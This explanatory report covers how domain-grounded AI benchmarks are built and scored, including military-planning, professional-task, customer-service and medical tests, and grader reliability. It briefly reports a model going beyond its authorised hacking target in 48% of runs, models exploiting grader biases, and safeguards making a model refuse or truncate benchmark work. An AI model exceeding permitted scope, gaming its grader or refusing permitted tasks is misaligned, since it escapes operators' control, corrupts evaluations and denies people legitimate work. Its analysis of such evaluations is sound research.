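Patwardhan and colleagues estimate $H$ at 404 minutes and $R$ at 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a professional, so $M$ was about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate $w$ was 39%, so $T$ comes to about 360 minutes, only 11% less than $H$. If $w$ were 84.9%, counting ties as good enough, and the other figures stayed the same, $T$ would be about 175 minutes, most of it spent reviewing. The formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

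### Keeping the answers out of reach

Finally, the builders have to withhold from the system anything that reveals the answer. In a test based on calls to the night line, that includes the hospital's later diagnosis and the nurse's note that an ambulance is on its way.

Military planning makes this step harder because a plan has no single right answer. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests mission analysis, the stage at which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Its builders, from the companies Scale AI and Data Machines, created ten fictional crises. For each crisis, a model receives ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote the documents because real ones are too sensitive to use. Some reports are unconfirmed and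 some figures conflict, and a good brief has to acknowledge this.

A finished mission analysis normally leads to further documents, such as orders to individual units. The builders used such documents to work out what a good brief should contain, but did not give them to the models. Before every run, software checks that the model will receive only the permitted files.

The resulting rubrics contain 1,257 items, each with a severity label the experts fixed in advance. A brief loses more marks for missing a critical point than for missing a useful nuance. The rubrics also penalise errors such as treating a moderately confident assessment as a confirmed fact. A model grader scores each brief against the rubric without seeing the documents.

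Of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of the items right. Across models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated outright in a single document, 49% for points that combined several facts and 33% for judgements the model had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, a table lists seven governments that have offered help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". Checking the brief for false statements would not have caught this omission, but staff who had to telephone the embassies would have noticed it.

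The test also revealed a problem largely unrelated to planning skill when Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs, including all five on one of the crises. The builders graded the fragments as they stood because a real planning staff would have received the same thing. Excluding those nine briefs would have raised the model's overall score from 0.43 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

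MA-Bench has no human baseline, so it is unclear how good a score of 62% is. Planners graded some of the models' briefs but wrote none, because a brief takes a planning team a week or more. A brief has to cover about 110 desirable points in 3,000 words, or about 27 words per point, so people might miss many of them too. Without the word limit, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.49 to 0.56. The results are good evidence about which kinds of points models leave out, but they don't show whether a human staff would leave out fewer. Ten crises are also too few to separate models with similar scores.

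### Choices that can bias the result

The organisation that pays for a test usually influences its content. Microsoft tested its own diagnostic system. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says GDPval is meant to track the company's own models and others. A rival's model led the first GDPval results, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but OpenAI decided which occupations to include, what kinds of work to leave out and which tools each model could use. If the developer of the patient-advice system paid for its test, it could leave out groups of patients whom the system serves badly, and the remaining cases could all still be realistic and correctly marked. The health service can reduce this risk by having clinicians with no stake in the product choose the cases.

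Even an independently funded test can be skewed towards cases that are easy to collect. NIST funded the finance scenarios, but every use the experts described was internal to their organisations. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reluctant to discuss customer-facing systems, or may have considered them riskier. The organisations included some of the largest US financial institutions, and several experts pointed out that smaller ones depend more on outside suppliers. A small bank may therefore learn little from the scenarios about a chatbot it buys for its customers.

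The night line's recordings similarly omit people who avoid the telephone because of deafness, poor English or embarrassment, and these people may be the most likely to use a written service. Medical journals are another convenient source, since their cases come with a diagnosis and a full account of the evidence. However, journal editors, like examiners, prefer instructive cases to common complaints such as sore throats.

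Even the format of the work can change the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. A test split evenly between the two would have given it 31%. Some of the difference comes from occupation, because different occupations produce different kinds of documents. But a law firm that mostly writes plain text would still have been wrong to rely on the overall figure.

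Builders often prefer difficult cases because easy ones don't distinguish well between systems. In the MAI-DxO study, the AI led physicians by 47 points on the very hard cases and by 33 on more typical ones, where the physicians scored 11 points higher and the AI 3 points lower. A hospital that saw only the results on the very hard cases would overestimate the AI's advantage in everyday work. Selection can also make AI systems look worse. If builders discard every case that current models get right, the remaining cases leave plenty of room for improvement, but the failure rate on them doesn't measure how often the models fail in use. GDPval's builders used models to flag tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes, although short requests make up much of many people's working day.

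Tests also tend to supply context that workers normally have to find for themselves. Experts judged 89% of GDPval's tasks well specified, and the benchmark leaves out work that requires extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. To see how much the clear instructions helped, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5.5's 84.9% therefore applies to tasks with clear instructions, and a manager who sends one-line requests should expect worse results.

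For the patient-advice system, the equivalent mistake would be to state every symptom in the patient's first message. That would make marking easier, but the system would no longer need to ask the right question, which may be the hardest part of the job.

### How a domain test becomes a static benchmark

If its builders stop changing the cases, a domain-grounded test becomes a static benchmark with the same risk of leaked answers. MA-Bench's builders could at first rule out copied test material because none of the documents or rubrics were on the public internet. They have since published the documents, the rubrics and every graded brief, with reasons for the failed items. Other researchers can now check the work, but future models may learn from the published material. OpenAI has likewise published the requests and reference files for 220 GDPval tasks.

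The domain also changes while the test stays the same. New guidelines can make last year's correct advice wrong, and longer waits for ambulances can change what a patient should do. As people come to trust the night service, they may also bring it problems they used to take straight to hospital.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval need not saturate, because evaluators can switch from comparing models with professionals to comparing them with increasingly strong models. Something like this has happened. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6*, published in July 2026, gives scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, and omits the comparison with professionals that the company had reported in April. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning a comparison.

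Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026 with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The scale is set by fixing a DeepSeek model at 1,600, so the ratings rank models against each other but don't measure how they compare with professionals.

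An earlier version included human experts and, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, placed them at about 1,000 points. If that is right, the two forms of GDPval gave different results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's July table gives the model 962 points, slightly below the experts, but in April it had matched or beaten professionals in 67.3% of comparisons. Differences in tools, graders and the treatment of ties could all contribute. Replacing the human baseline kept the leaderboard useful for ranking models but removed the comparison with human experts, which an employer would most want.

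A health service can avoid some of this by keeping the method fixed and changing the cases. Each winter it could draw new scenarios from recent calls, have different clinicians check them, and give them to both the nurses and the system. If both scored lower than the year before, the new cases would probably be harder. If only the system's score fell, the service would have reason to look for a change in the product or for leaked answers to the old cases. Testing the nurses every year would cost more, but without their scores the service could mistake easier cases for a better system.

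## How open-ended professional work is scored

An answer key is enough to mark a multiple-choice question, but a reply to a worried patient, a changed flight booking or a credit memo can be good or bad in many ways. The builders of a domain-grounded test therefore have to choose what the grader looks at, and whether the grader is a program, a person or a language model. Four methods are common.

| Method | What it looks at | What it can miss |
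|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The records or files an agent leaves behind | What the agent told the customer, and how it got the result |
| Rubric | Whether an answer meets each criterion on a list | Anything the list's writers did not think of |
| Blind comparison by experts | Which of two pieces of work is better | Whether either is good enough to use |
| Model grader | Whatever its instructions tell it to judge | Mistakes the grading model would make itself |

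A model grader usually replaces an expert, either marking answers against a rubric or choosing the better of two pieces of work. It has the weaknesses of whichever method it uses, as well as its own.

### Checking the final state

Some work leaves a record that a program can check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state, which the builders specified in advance. If a customer asks to move a flight from Friday to Saturday and the policy allows it, the database must contain the Saturday booking and no longer contain the Friday one.

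This check takes few resources to run and produces the same result every time, however the agent words its replies. It works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the customer would be happy with either of two Saturday flights but the builders listed only one, the check fails an agent that books the other.

Checking the database also misses some failures. An agent that makes the right change can pass even if it told the customer that a £60 change was free or read out another passenger's details. When the policy forbids a change, the correct final state is the same as the initial one, so an agent that crashes before changing anything also passes.

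A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also act. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares these tasks to technical support, where both sides must act to fix the problem. The final state then depends partly on the customer, so a failure could mean that the agent gave poor instructions or that the simulated customer did not follow good ones. A simulated customer may also be easier or harder to deal with than a person.

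When an agent has a lot of freedom, how it reaches a result can matter more than the result itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the test scored only the result, it could count some of those intrusions as successes.

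### Points for each criterion

Graders usually need a rubric to score advice because there is no database for them to check. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It has 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 medical specialties and seven themes, including emergency medicine and global health.

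Each conversation has its own rubric, and the benchmark has 48,562 criteria in total, roughly ten per conversation. They fall into five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions. A criterion carries positive points if a good answer should meet it, and negative points if it describes a mistake. The system under test writes the next reply in the conversation, and GPT-4.1 then marks each criterion separately as met or not met.

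Take the man of 58 who has had pressure in his chest since dinner, and suppose that his rubric has three criteria:

- +10 points if the reply tells him to call an ambulance now
- +5 points if it tells him not to drive himself to hospital
- −8 points if it suggests taking someone else's prescription tablets

A system tells him to call an ambulance and to take one of his wife's blood-pressure tablets while he waits. It doesn't mention driving. The reply earns 10 points for the ambulance and loses 8 for the tablets, which leaves 2. A perfect reply would earn 15, so the score is 2/15, or about 13%. In general, if criterion $j$ is worth $p_j$ points and $m_j$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise,

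$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, m_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}.$$

Without the tablets, the same reply would have scored 67%. A reply that suggested the tablets and did nothing else would have scored −53%.

The points reflect the doctors' judgement of how much each criterion matters, but adding them up lets small merits make up for a serious failure. Suppose a longer rubric gives 10 points for mentioning an ambulance and 3 points for each of ten lesser criteria, such as asking about allergies. A reply that meets all ten but never mentions an ambulance scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. A health service would still want to count that reply as a failure. Besides the average score, it could report the share of replies that miss any critical criterion.

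A rubric also cannot penalise a mistake its writers did not expect. If the system had told the man to take a hot bath and no criterion mentioned baths, the advice would not have lowered the system's score.

OpenAI also released two narrower versions of the benchmark. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. Scores that OpenAI published for some of its older models show how much the choice of conversations and criteria matters.

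| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

A press release could truthfully report o3's score as 93% or 32%. The models' ranking also changes. The small open model gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-4o by more than ten points on the full benchmark but trailed it by six on the criteria that doctors had agreed on. A buyer who cared most about avoiding widely recognised mistakes would have had reason to prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower overall score.

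HealthBench also measures a system's worst reply across several attempts at the same conversation. If five attempts score 80%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 20%, the average is 65% but the worst is 20%. A patient gets only one of those replies and cannot tell which. The Decoder reports OpenAI's view that its models had improved greatly on this measure but still needed work.

### Asking experts which answer is better

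When experts score answers by comparing them, nobody has to list in advance everything that makes an answer good. GDPval's graders, for example, choose between a professional's work and a model's without knowing which is which. They can reject work for a mistake nobody predicted, or reject a memo that covers every point but is tedious to read.

However, a comparison doesn't show whether either reply is good enough. If two replies both tell the man with chest pressure to see his doctor on Monday, the clearer one wins, even though he may need emergency care. Experts also cost far more than a program, and they may recognise a chatbot by its style even without being told the source.

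OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians replied to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users get, above the physicians on every quality it judged. It also found that the physicians' replies more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context.

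This is good evidence that the model writes better replies than doctors in this format. It is weaker evidence that the model gives better care, because doctors rarely write chat messages to patients they have never met. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation when it compared physicians with models on HealthBench. A doctor on the telephone would ask a question and wait for the reply, and might hear that the caller was short of breath.

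### How far to trust a model grader

Marking one set of replies to all 5,000 HealthBench conversations takes close to 50,000 judgements. Paying physicians to do that for every new version of a model would be impractical, so the benchmark uses GPT-4.1 instead. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of physicians and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another.

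That result supports using the model for routine marking, but it has two weaknesses. Agreement can be high by chance. If two doctors each marked a random 80% of criteria as met, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of them. Actual agreement of 84% would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On HealthBench Consensus, where most models earned around 90% of the points, a grader that approved almost everything would look accurate.

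Two pairs of graders can also agree equally often but disagree about different criteria. Two doctors may differ over whether a reply explained uncertainty clearly, but hardly ever over whether it told the patient to call an ambulance. A model grader could agree with a doctor just as often overall, but make its mistakes when judging whether the reply told the patient to call an ambulance. Evaluators can check for this by reporting agreement separately for the criteria with the most points.

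To see what marking errors do to a ranking, let $t$ be the share of criteria that a system really meets. Let $h$ be the share of those that the grader credits, and $f$ the share of unmet criteria that it credits by mistake. Counting all criteria equally, the measured share is

$$q = h\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

Suppose that System A meets 62% of the criteria and System B meets 60%. If the grader credits 90% of met criteria and 15% of unmet ones for both systems, A scores 61.5% and B scores 60%. The gap shrinks slightly, but A still ranks first. Now suppose that B's style leads the grader to credit 25% of B's unmet criteria. B's score rises to 64%, ahead of A. The grader is still right about 88% of the criteria for A and 84% for B, so a check of its overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

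Model graders have several known biases that can produce such uneven errors. They tend to favour longer answers, even when the extra text adds little. The order in which they read two answers can affect which one they choose. They may also prefer text like their own, which gives an advantage to models from the same family. A system trained against a particular grader can learn to exploit any of these biases.

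Some remedies are simple. An evaluator can run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. They can pad an answer with harmless filler to see whether the grader rewards length. To test whether a grader favors models from its own family, they can have another company's model mark the same replies. If the gap between two systems then disappears, the original grader probably caused it. Even if the gap remains, the two graders could share a bias, so experts need to mark a sample as well, as military planners did for MA-Bench.

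### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test for systems that help clinicians. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors wrote the conversations and scored them in several stages. About a third of the conversations come from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models.

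OpenAI also included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared. Suppose they make up a tenth of clinicians' conversations, and a system scores 30% on them and 70% on the rest. It would average 66% in ordinary use, but 56% on a test where the hardest conversations make up 35%. The published score is therefore not an estimate of how well a system does in ordinary use.

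Physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote replies to the same conversations and scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that can search medical literature, scored highest, at 59.0.

The product scored 11 points higher than the model it contains, whereas Wu and colleagues found that products scored lower than the models behind them. Both results can be true, because a clinical search tool can improve a model's answers while another product's settings make them worse.

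Most positive criteria in a rubric reward something that a reply includes, so a system can gain points by writing more, which is a problem when readers are busy. OpenAI therefore reports a length-adjusted score, which reduces the advantage of long replies. For example, if one system's 300-word reply scores 60 and another's 900-word reply scores 64, deducting one point for every 100 words beyond 300 would lower the longer reply's score to 58, below the shorter one's. This rate is invented, but any rate requires a judgement about how much extra reading a useful detail is worth, and a clinician between appointments might reasonably judge that differently from one writing a report at home.

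By September 2026, general models had passed 60% on the length-adjusted score, according to OpenAI.

| Model | HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Anthropic's safeguards made Claude Fable 5.1 refuse, OpenAI substituted a reply from Claude Opus 5, so the 58.1% reflects both models. Each score is the model's best across settings for how long it reasons, and taking the best of several runs tends to raise a score slightly. Comparing these scores with the physicians' 43.7 is fair only if the same length adjustment applies to both.

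### When the developer sets the test

OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional, supplies the model that grades it and makes the product that came first in April. The grader might favour OpenAI's own models, but the company's choice of criteria could matter more. OpenAI says its health work draws on more than 260 physicians from 60 countries, covering 49 languages and 26 specialties. These figures almost exactly match those for the group behind HealthBench. The physicians' feedback shapes how ChatGPT answers health questions and also becomes criteria for judging the answers. ChatGPT could therefore have learned what these doctors consider a good reply without seeing any test questions. Another company's model, trained on different doctors' advice, might lose points for answering in a different but equally sound way.

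Some evidence also counts against a large bias. GPT-5.4 on its own beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points in April. In September, Claude Fable 5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test, with an OpenAI grader. OpenAI has published the conversations and rubrics, so a rival can have another model grade the replies, although publication also makes leaks into training data more likely. The company points out that its models also lead on two outside evaluations, MedMarks and Stanford's set of medical tests, MedHELM.

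A bias that favours all chatbots equally could still distort the comparison with physicians. Rubrics reward thorough written answers, which language models produce easily and doctors rarely have reason to write. But the physicians who judged the replies in the June panel also preferred the model's, so bias in a model grader cannot be the whole explanation. The selection of hard cases probably works against the models, since doctors chose some of them because they exposed models' weaknesses rather than because they were hard for people.

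On balance, the scores are good evidence that models have improved at written medical advice and now do it at least as well as physicians working in the same format. But they don't reliably show which product is better when scores differ by two or three points, especially if one product comes from the company that designed the test. A hospital could depend less on OpenAI's choices by having its own clinicians write criteria for 100 recent questions and mark the replies without seeing the product's name.

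### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a refund correctly once may get the same refund wrong the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. The simplest way to estimate pass^8 is to run every task eight times and calculate the fraction of tasks with no failures.

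If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or 43%. Coding benchmarks often report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is much higher. At 50% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 99.6%, while the chance that all eight succeed is 0.4%. Counting any success is suitable for a programmer who can run tests and keep the version that works, but a customer normally gets only one attempt.

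Tasks usually differ in difficulty, which changes the calculation. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k.$$

The following agents all succeed on 90% of attempts.

| Success rate by task | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
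| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when every task is equally hard. If an evaluator knows only that an agent succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8 could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and the evaluator has to run repeated trials to measure it.

The agents in the table need different remedies. If every task has a 90% success rate, a failure can affect any customer, and retrying failed tasks once would raise the share solved to 99%. If the agent always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, retrying doesn't help, but the company can identify those requests and send them to its staff.

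Pass^8 measures how consistently an agent handles the same request. This matters for fairness between customers and for a company that wants to know whether the agent will behave tomorrow as it did in testing. A high pass^8 does not mean that the next eight customers will all get good service, because different customers bring different requests. If those requests arrive at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 43% for each agent in the table.

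In 2024, leading agents such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks, and pass^8 in the retail tasks was below 25%. These figures are too old to describe current agents. They also include some inconsistency caused by the simulated customer rather than the agent, because the customer may word the request differently or reveal details in a different order each time.

### How many cases a score needs

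Even with a perfect grader, a score from a small test is imprecise. Suppose that the patient-advice system handles 80 of 100 randomly chosen cases correctly. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the system's success rate on cases of this kind plausibly lies anywhere between 72% and 88%. At the lower end, it fails more than twice as often as at the upper end.

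| Number of cases | 95% margin around a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points either way |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, which is expensive when clinicians have to write and check each one. The 114 telecoms tasks in τ²-bench would give a margin of about 7 points around the same score.

Running the same cases again takes less work than writing new ones, but it gives a less precise score than the same number of results from new cases. Suppose a system always succeeds on half of 100 cases and succeeds 60% of the time on the others, for an average of 80%. Eight attempts at each case produce 800 results with a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for 800 separate cases. The error is larger because repeats average out the chance variation within each case but not the variation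 that comes from the choice of cases. If the system always succeeded on 80 of the cases and always failed on the other 20, repeating them would not reduce the standard error at all.

Rubric scores have the same problem. On a test of 500 medical conversations, a system's scores for single conversations might typically fall about 35 points above or below its average. The standard error would then be about 1.6 points for the average and about 2.2 points for the difference between two such systems, so GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two systems' scores on each conversation would reduce the standard error of the difference, because both systems tend to lose points on the same difficult cases.

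## Stress-testing by changing the details of a scenario

Changing one detail of a case can reveal what a system's advice depends on, whereas repeating the same case adds little precision to its score. Suppose the system tells the man with chest pressure to call an ambulance. In a second version, he adds that his wife thinks it is indigestion, and the system tells him to book an appointment. If this happens reliably over repeated runs, the wife's opinion caused the change, because the two messages are otherwise identical. Comparing different patients would give much weaker evidence, since those who mention a reassuring relative probably differ from the rest in other ways.

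### Changes with a predictable effect

Software engineers have long used this idea, which they call metamorphic testing, to check programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. For example, a flight search should never return more flights after the user adds a filter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the idea part of CheckList, a general method for testing language software.

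An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the city named in a complaint to an airline. A directional expectation test changes something that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive. Testers don't need to know the right rating for the original tweet, so they can use any number of real messages without paying people to label them.

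CheckList exposed faults that did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Google's commercial service for rating sentiment failed 21% of the tests that swapped one location for another, and 35% of those that added a negative sentence. BERT, a research model, was right 91% of the time on a benchmark for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but it failed on 98% of pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm. Those systems are long out of date, but the method suits any system that takes text.

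A system can pass both kinds of test and still be useless. A system that tells everybody to call an ambulance never changes its advice, so it passes every invariance test and never shifts its advice in the wrong direction. CheckList therefore also includes short, simple cases with known answers.

In medicine, a directional test might add a warning sign and check that the advice becomes more urgent. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* describes 20 pairs of cases, with the two cases in each pair differing in one clinical detail, such as a fever or a history of cancer. The advice was unstable in six pairs, mostly because it did not become more urgent when the warning sign appeared. With 20 pairs, the true rate of unstable advice for such cases could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%.

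### Exam questions without the right answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied an invariance test to MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The researchers took 100 questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, this replaced "Reassurance", which had been the right response to a patient. A clinician then checked whether the new option was the correct answer to each question, and it was for 68 of them. The patient and the medical facts stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the original answer should have picked the replacement.

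| Model | Right on the original questions | Right on the altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models relied more on familiar answer patterns than on reasoning. That conclusion assumes the alteration left the questions equally difficult, but it probably made them harder. A student can often spot the best of four options without being able to rule out the other three, and the second-best treatment may look defensible once the best one is removed. Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors, so part of the drop could occur in people too.

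The comparison between models is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 63 of the original questions right, but their scores on the altered ones differed by 17 questions, a large difference that the original exam did not show.

All six models are now old. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two that reason step by step before answering. Leading models now commonly work this way, so their scores would probably fall less than GPT-4o's did. Consistent with this, Claude Mythos Preview's score did not fall on Anthropic's rewritten chart questions, although those involved a different subject and a milder change.

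More recent medical evidence is more limited. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) still say that models do well on specialty exam questions but are weaker at complex medical reasoning, and they have built a benchmark with replaceable questions to measure the gap. In Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a medical safety test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and the older GPT-5.2 scored 60.9. However, AI models wrote the reference answers, and some of those models are also ranked.

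### Trying every combination

Changing one detail at a time can miss problems that appear only when two details occur together. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of the chosen details. Suppose the health service tests two additions to the chest-pressure message, the wife's opinion and the lack of a car. It runs each of the four versions many times. The table uses invented figures to show how often the system recommends an ambulance.

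| | Transport not mentioned | No car |
|---|---|---|
| Wife not mentioned | 98% | 96% |
| Wife suspects indigestion | 95% | 70% |

On its own, the wife's opinion costs 3 points and the lack of a car costs 2. An evaluator who had tested only single changes would expect the two together to cost about 5 points, but they cost 28. The difference is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

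$$(70 - 96) - (95 - 98) = -23 \text{ points}.$$

A factorial design is also efficient because every response counts towards the comparison for every factor. With four factors that each have two settings, every case has 16 versions, eight with each setting of any one factor. But each added factor doubles the number of versions, so ten factors would require 1,024 versions of every case.

### The ChatGPT Health stress test

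The best-known factorial test of medical advice examined ChatGPT Health. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began it two days after the product launched on 7 January 2026, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February. The journal also released the referees' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File* (2026), which gives much of the detail.

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 medical areas. Each came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history, and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The resulting 60 cases each went through 16 variations, for 960 responses in total. The variations combined four factors:

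- whether family or friends played down the symptoms
- whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport
- the patient's race
- whether the patient was a man or a woman

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. To set the correct answers, Ramaswamy collected guidelines from 56 medical societies, and three physicians separately used them to rate each case. Their agreement was very high, at 0.90 out of 1. They accepted only one level for half the cases and two neighbouring levels for the rest. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the physicians independent, but all three were authors of the study.

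Among the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), an error doctors call under-triage. In all 33, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also made the opposite error, over-triage, in 65% of responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home. On the borderline cases, 96% of its responses were acceptable.

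Only reassurance from family or friends had a statistically significant effect on the advice, and only in the borderline cases. It raised the share of responses that differed from the advice for the unaltered case from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is close to an even split, although the paper's abstract stresses that most went in that direction. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level that the physicians considered safe.

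The lack of a significant effect of race is not evidence of equal treatment. Under-triage varied so little between versions of the same case that the data were compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to seven and a half times the odds of being under-triaged.

Irrelevant details had their most striking effect on a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. At a referee's request, the team tested more such patients, using seven scenarios in two versions each. The banner appeared in only four of these 14 cases. Mount Sinai describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared less reliably when a patient had a specific method in mind. The results clearly show inconsistency, but they don't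 clearly show an inversion, since the banner appeared in one of the six cases with a method and three of the eight without.

### Two emergencies behind one percentage

The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from just two of the 30 scenarios, the only ones that were unambiguous emergencies. One was a worsening asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and the ketoacidosis case in five of 32 (16%), so a different pair of emergencies could have produced a very different figure.

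The team showed this when it tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. OpenAI may have updated the product in the two and a half weeks between the tests, but the contrast supports the team's view that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies well and struggled when the danger depended on how a condition was developing. In one asthma response, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and did not recommend emergency care.

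Thirty scenarios across 21 areas are also too few to compare specialties. The replies to the referees report under-triage of 88% for lung conditions and over-triage of 97% for digestive ones, but each figure comes from 32 versions of a single scenario. One referee argued that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most variations leave its answer unchanged. The repetition helped measure the effects of the four factors but added little information about emergencies in general.

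### How much the format mattered

In each prompt, the team told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question, and to state its confidence. A referee doubted that real patients would write this way and suggested letting the model answer freely. The team replied that a letter answer needs no interpretation, and argued that clear and complete information made the test easier than real use, so the model was unlikely to do better with real patients. The team had tried only one prompt template and had no evidence on how much the wording mattered.

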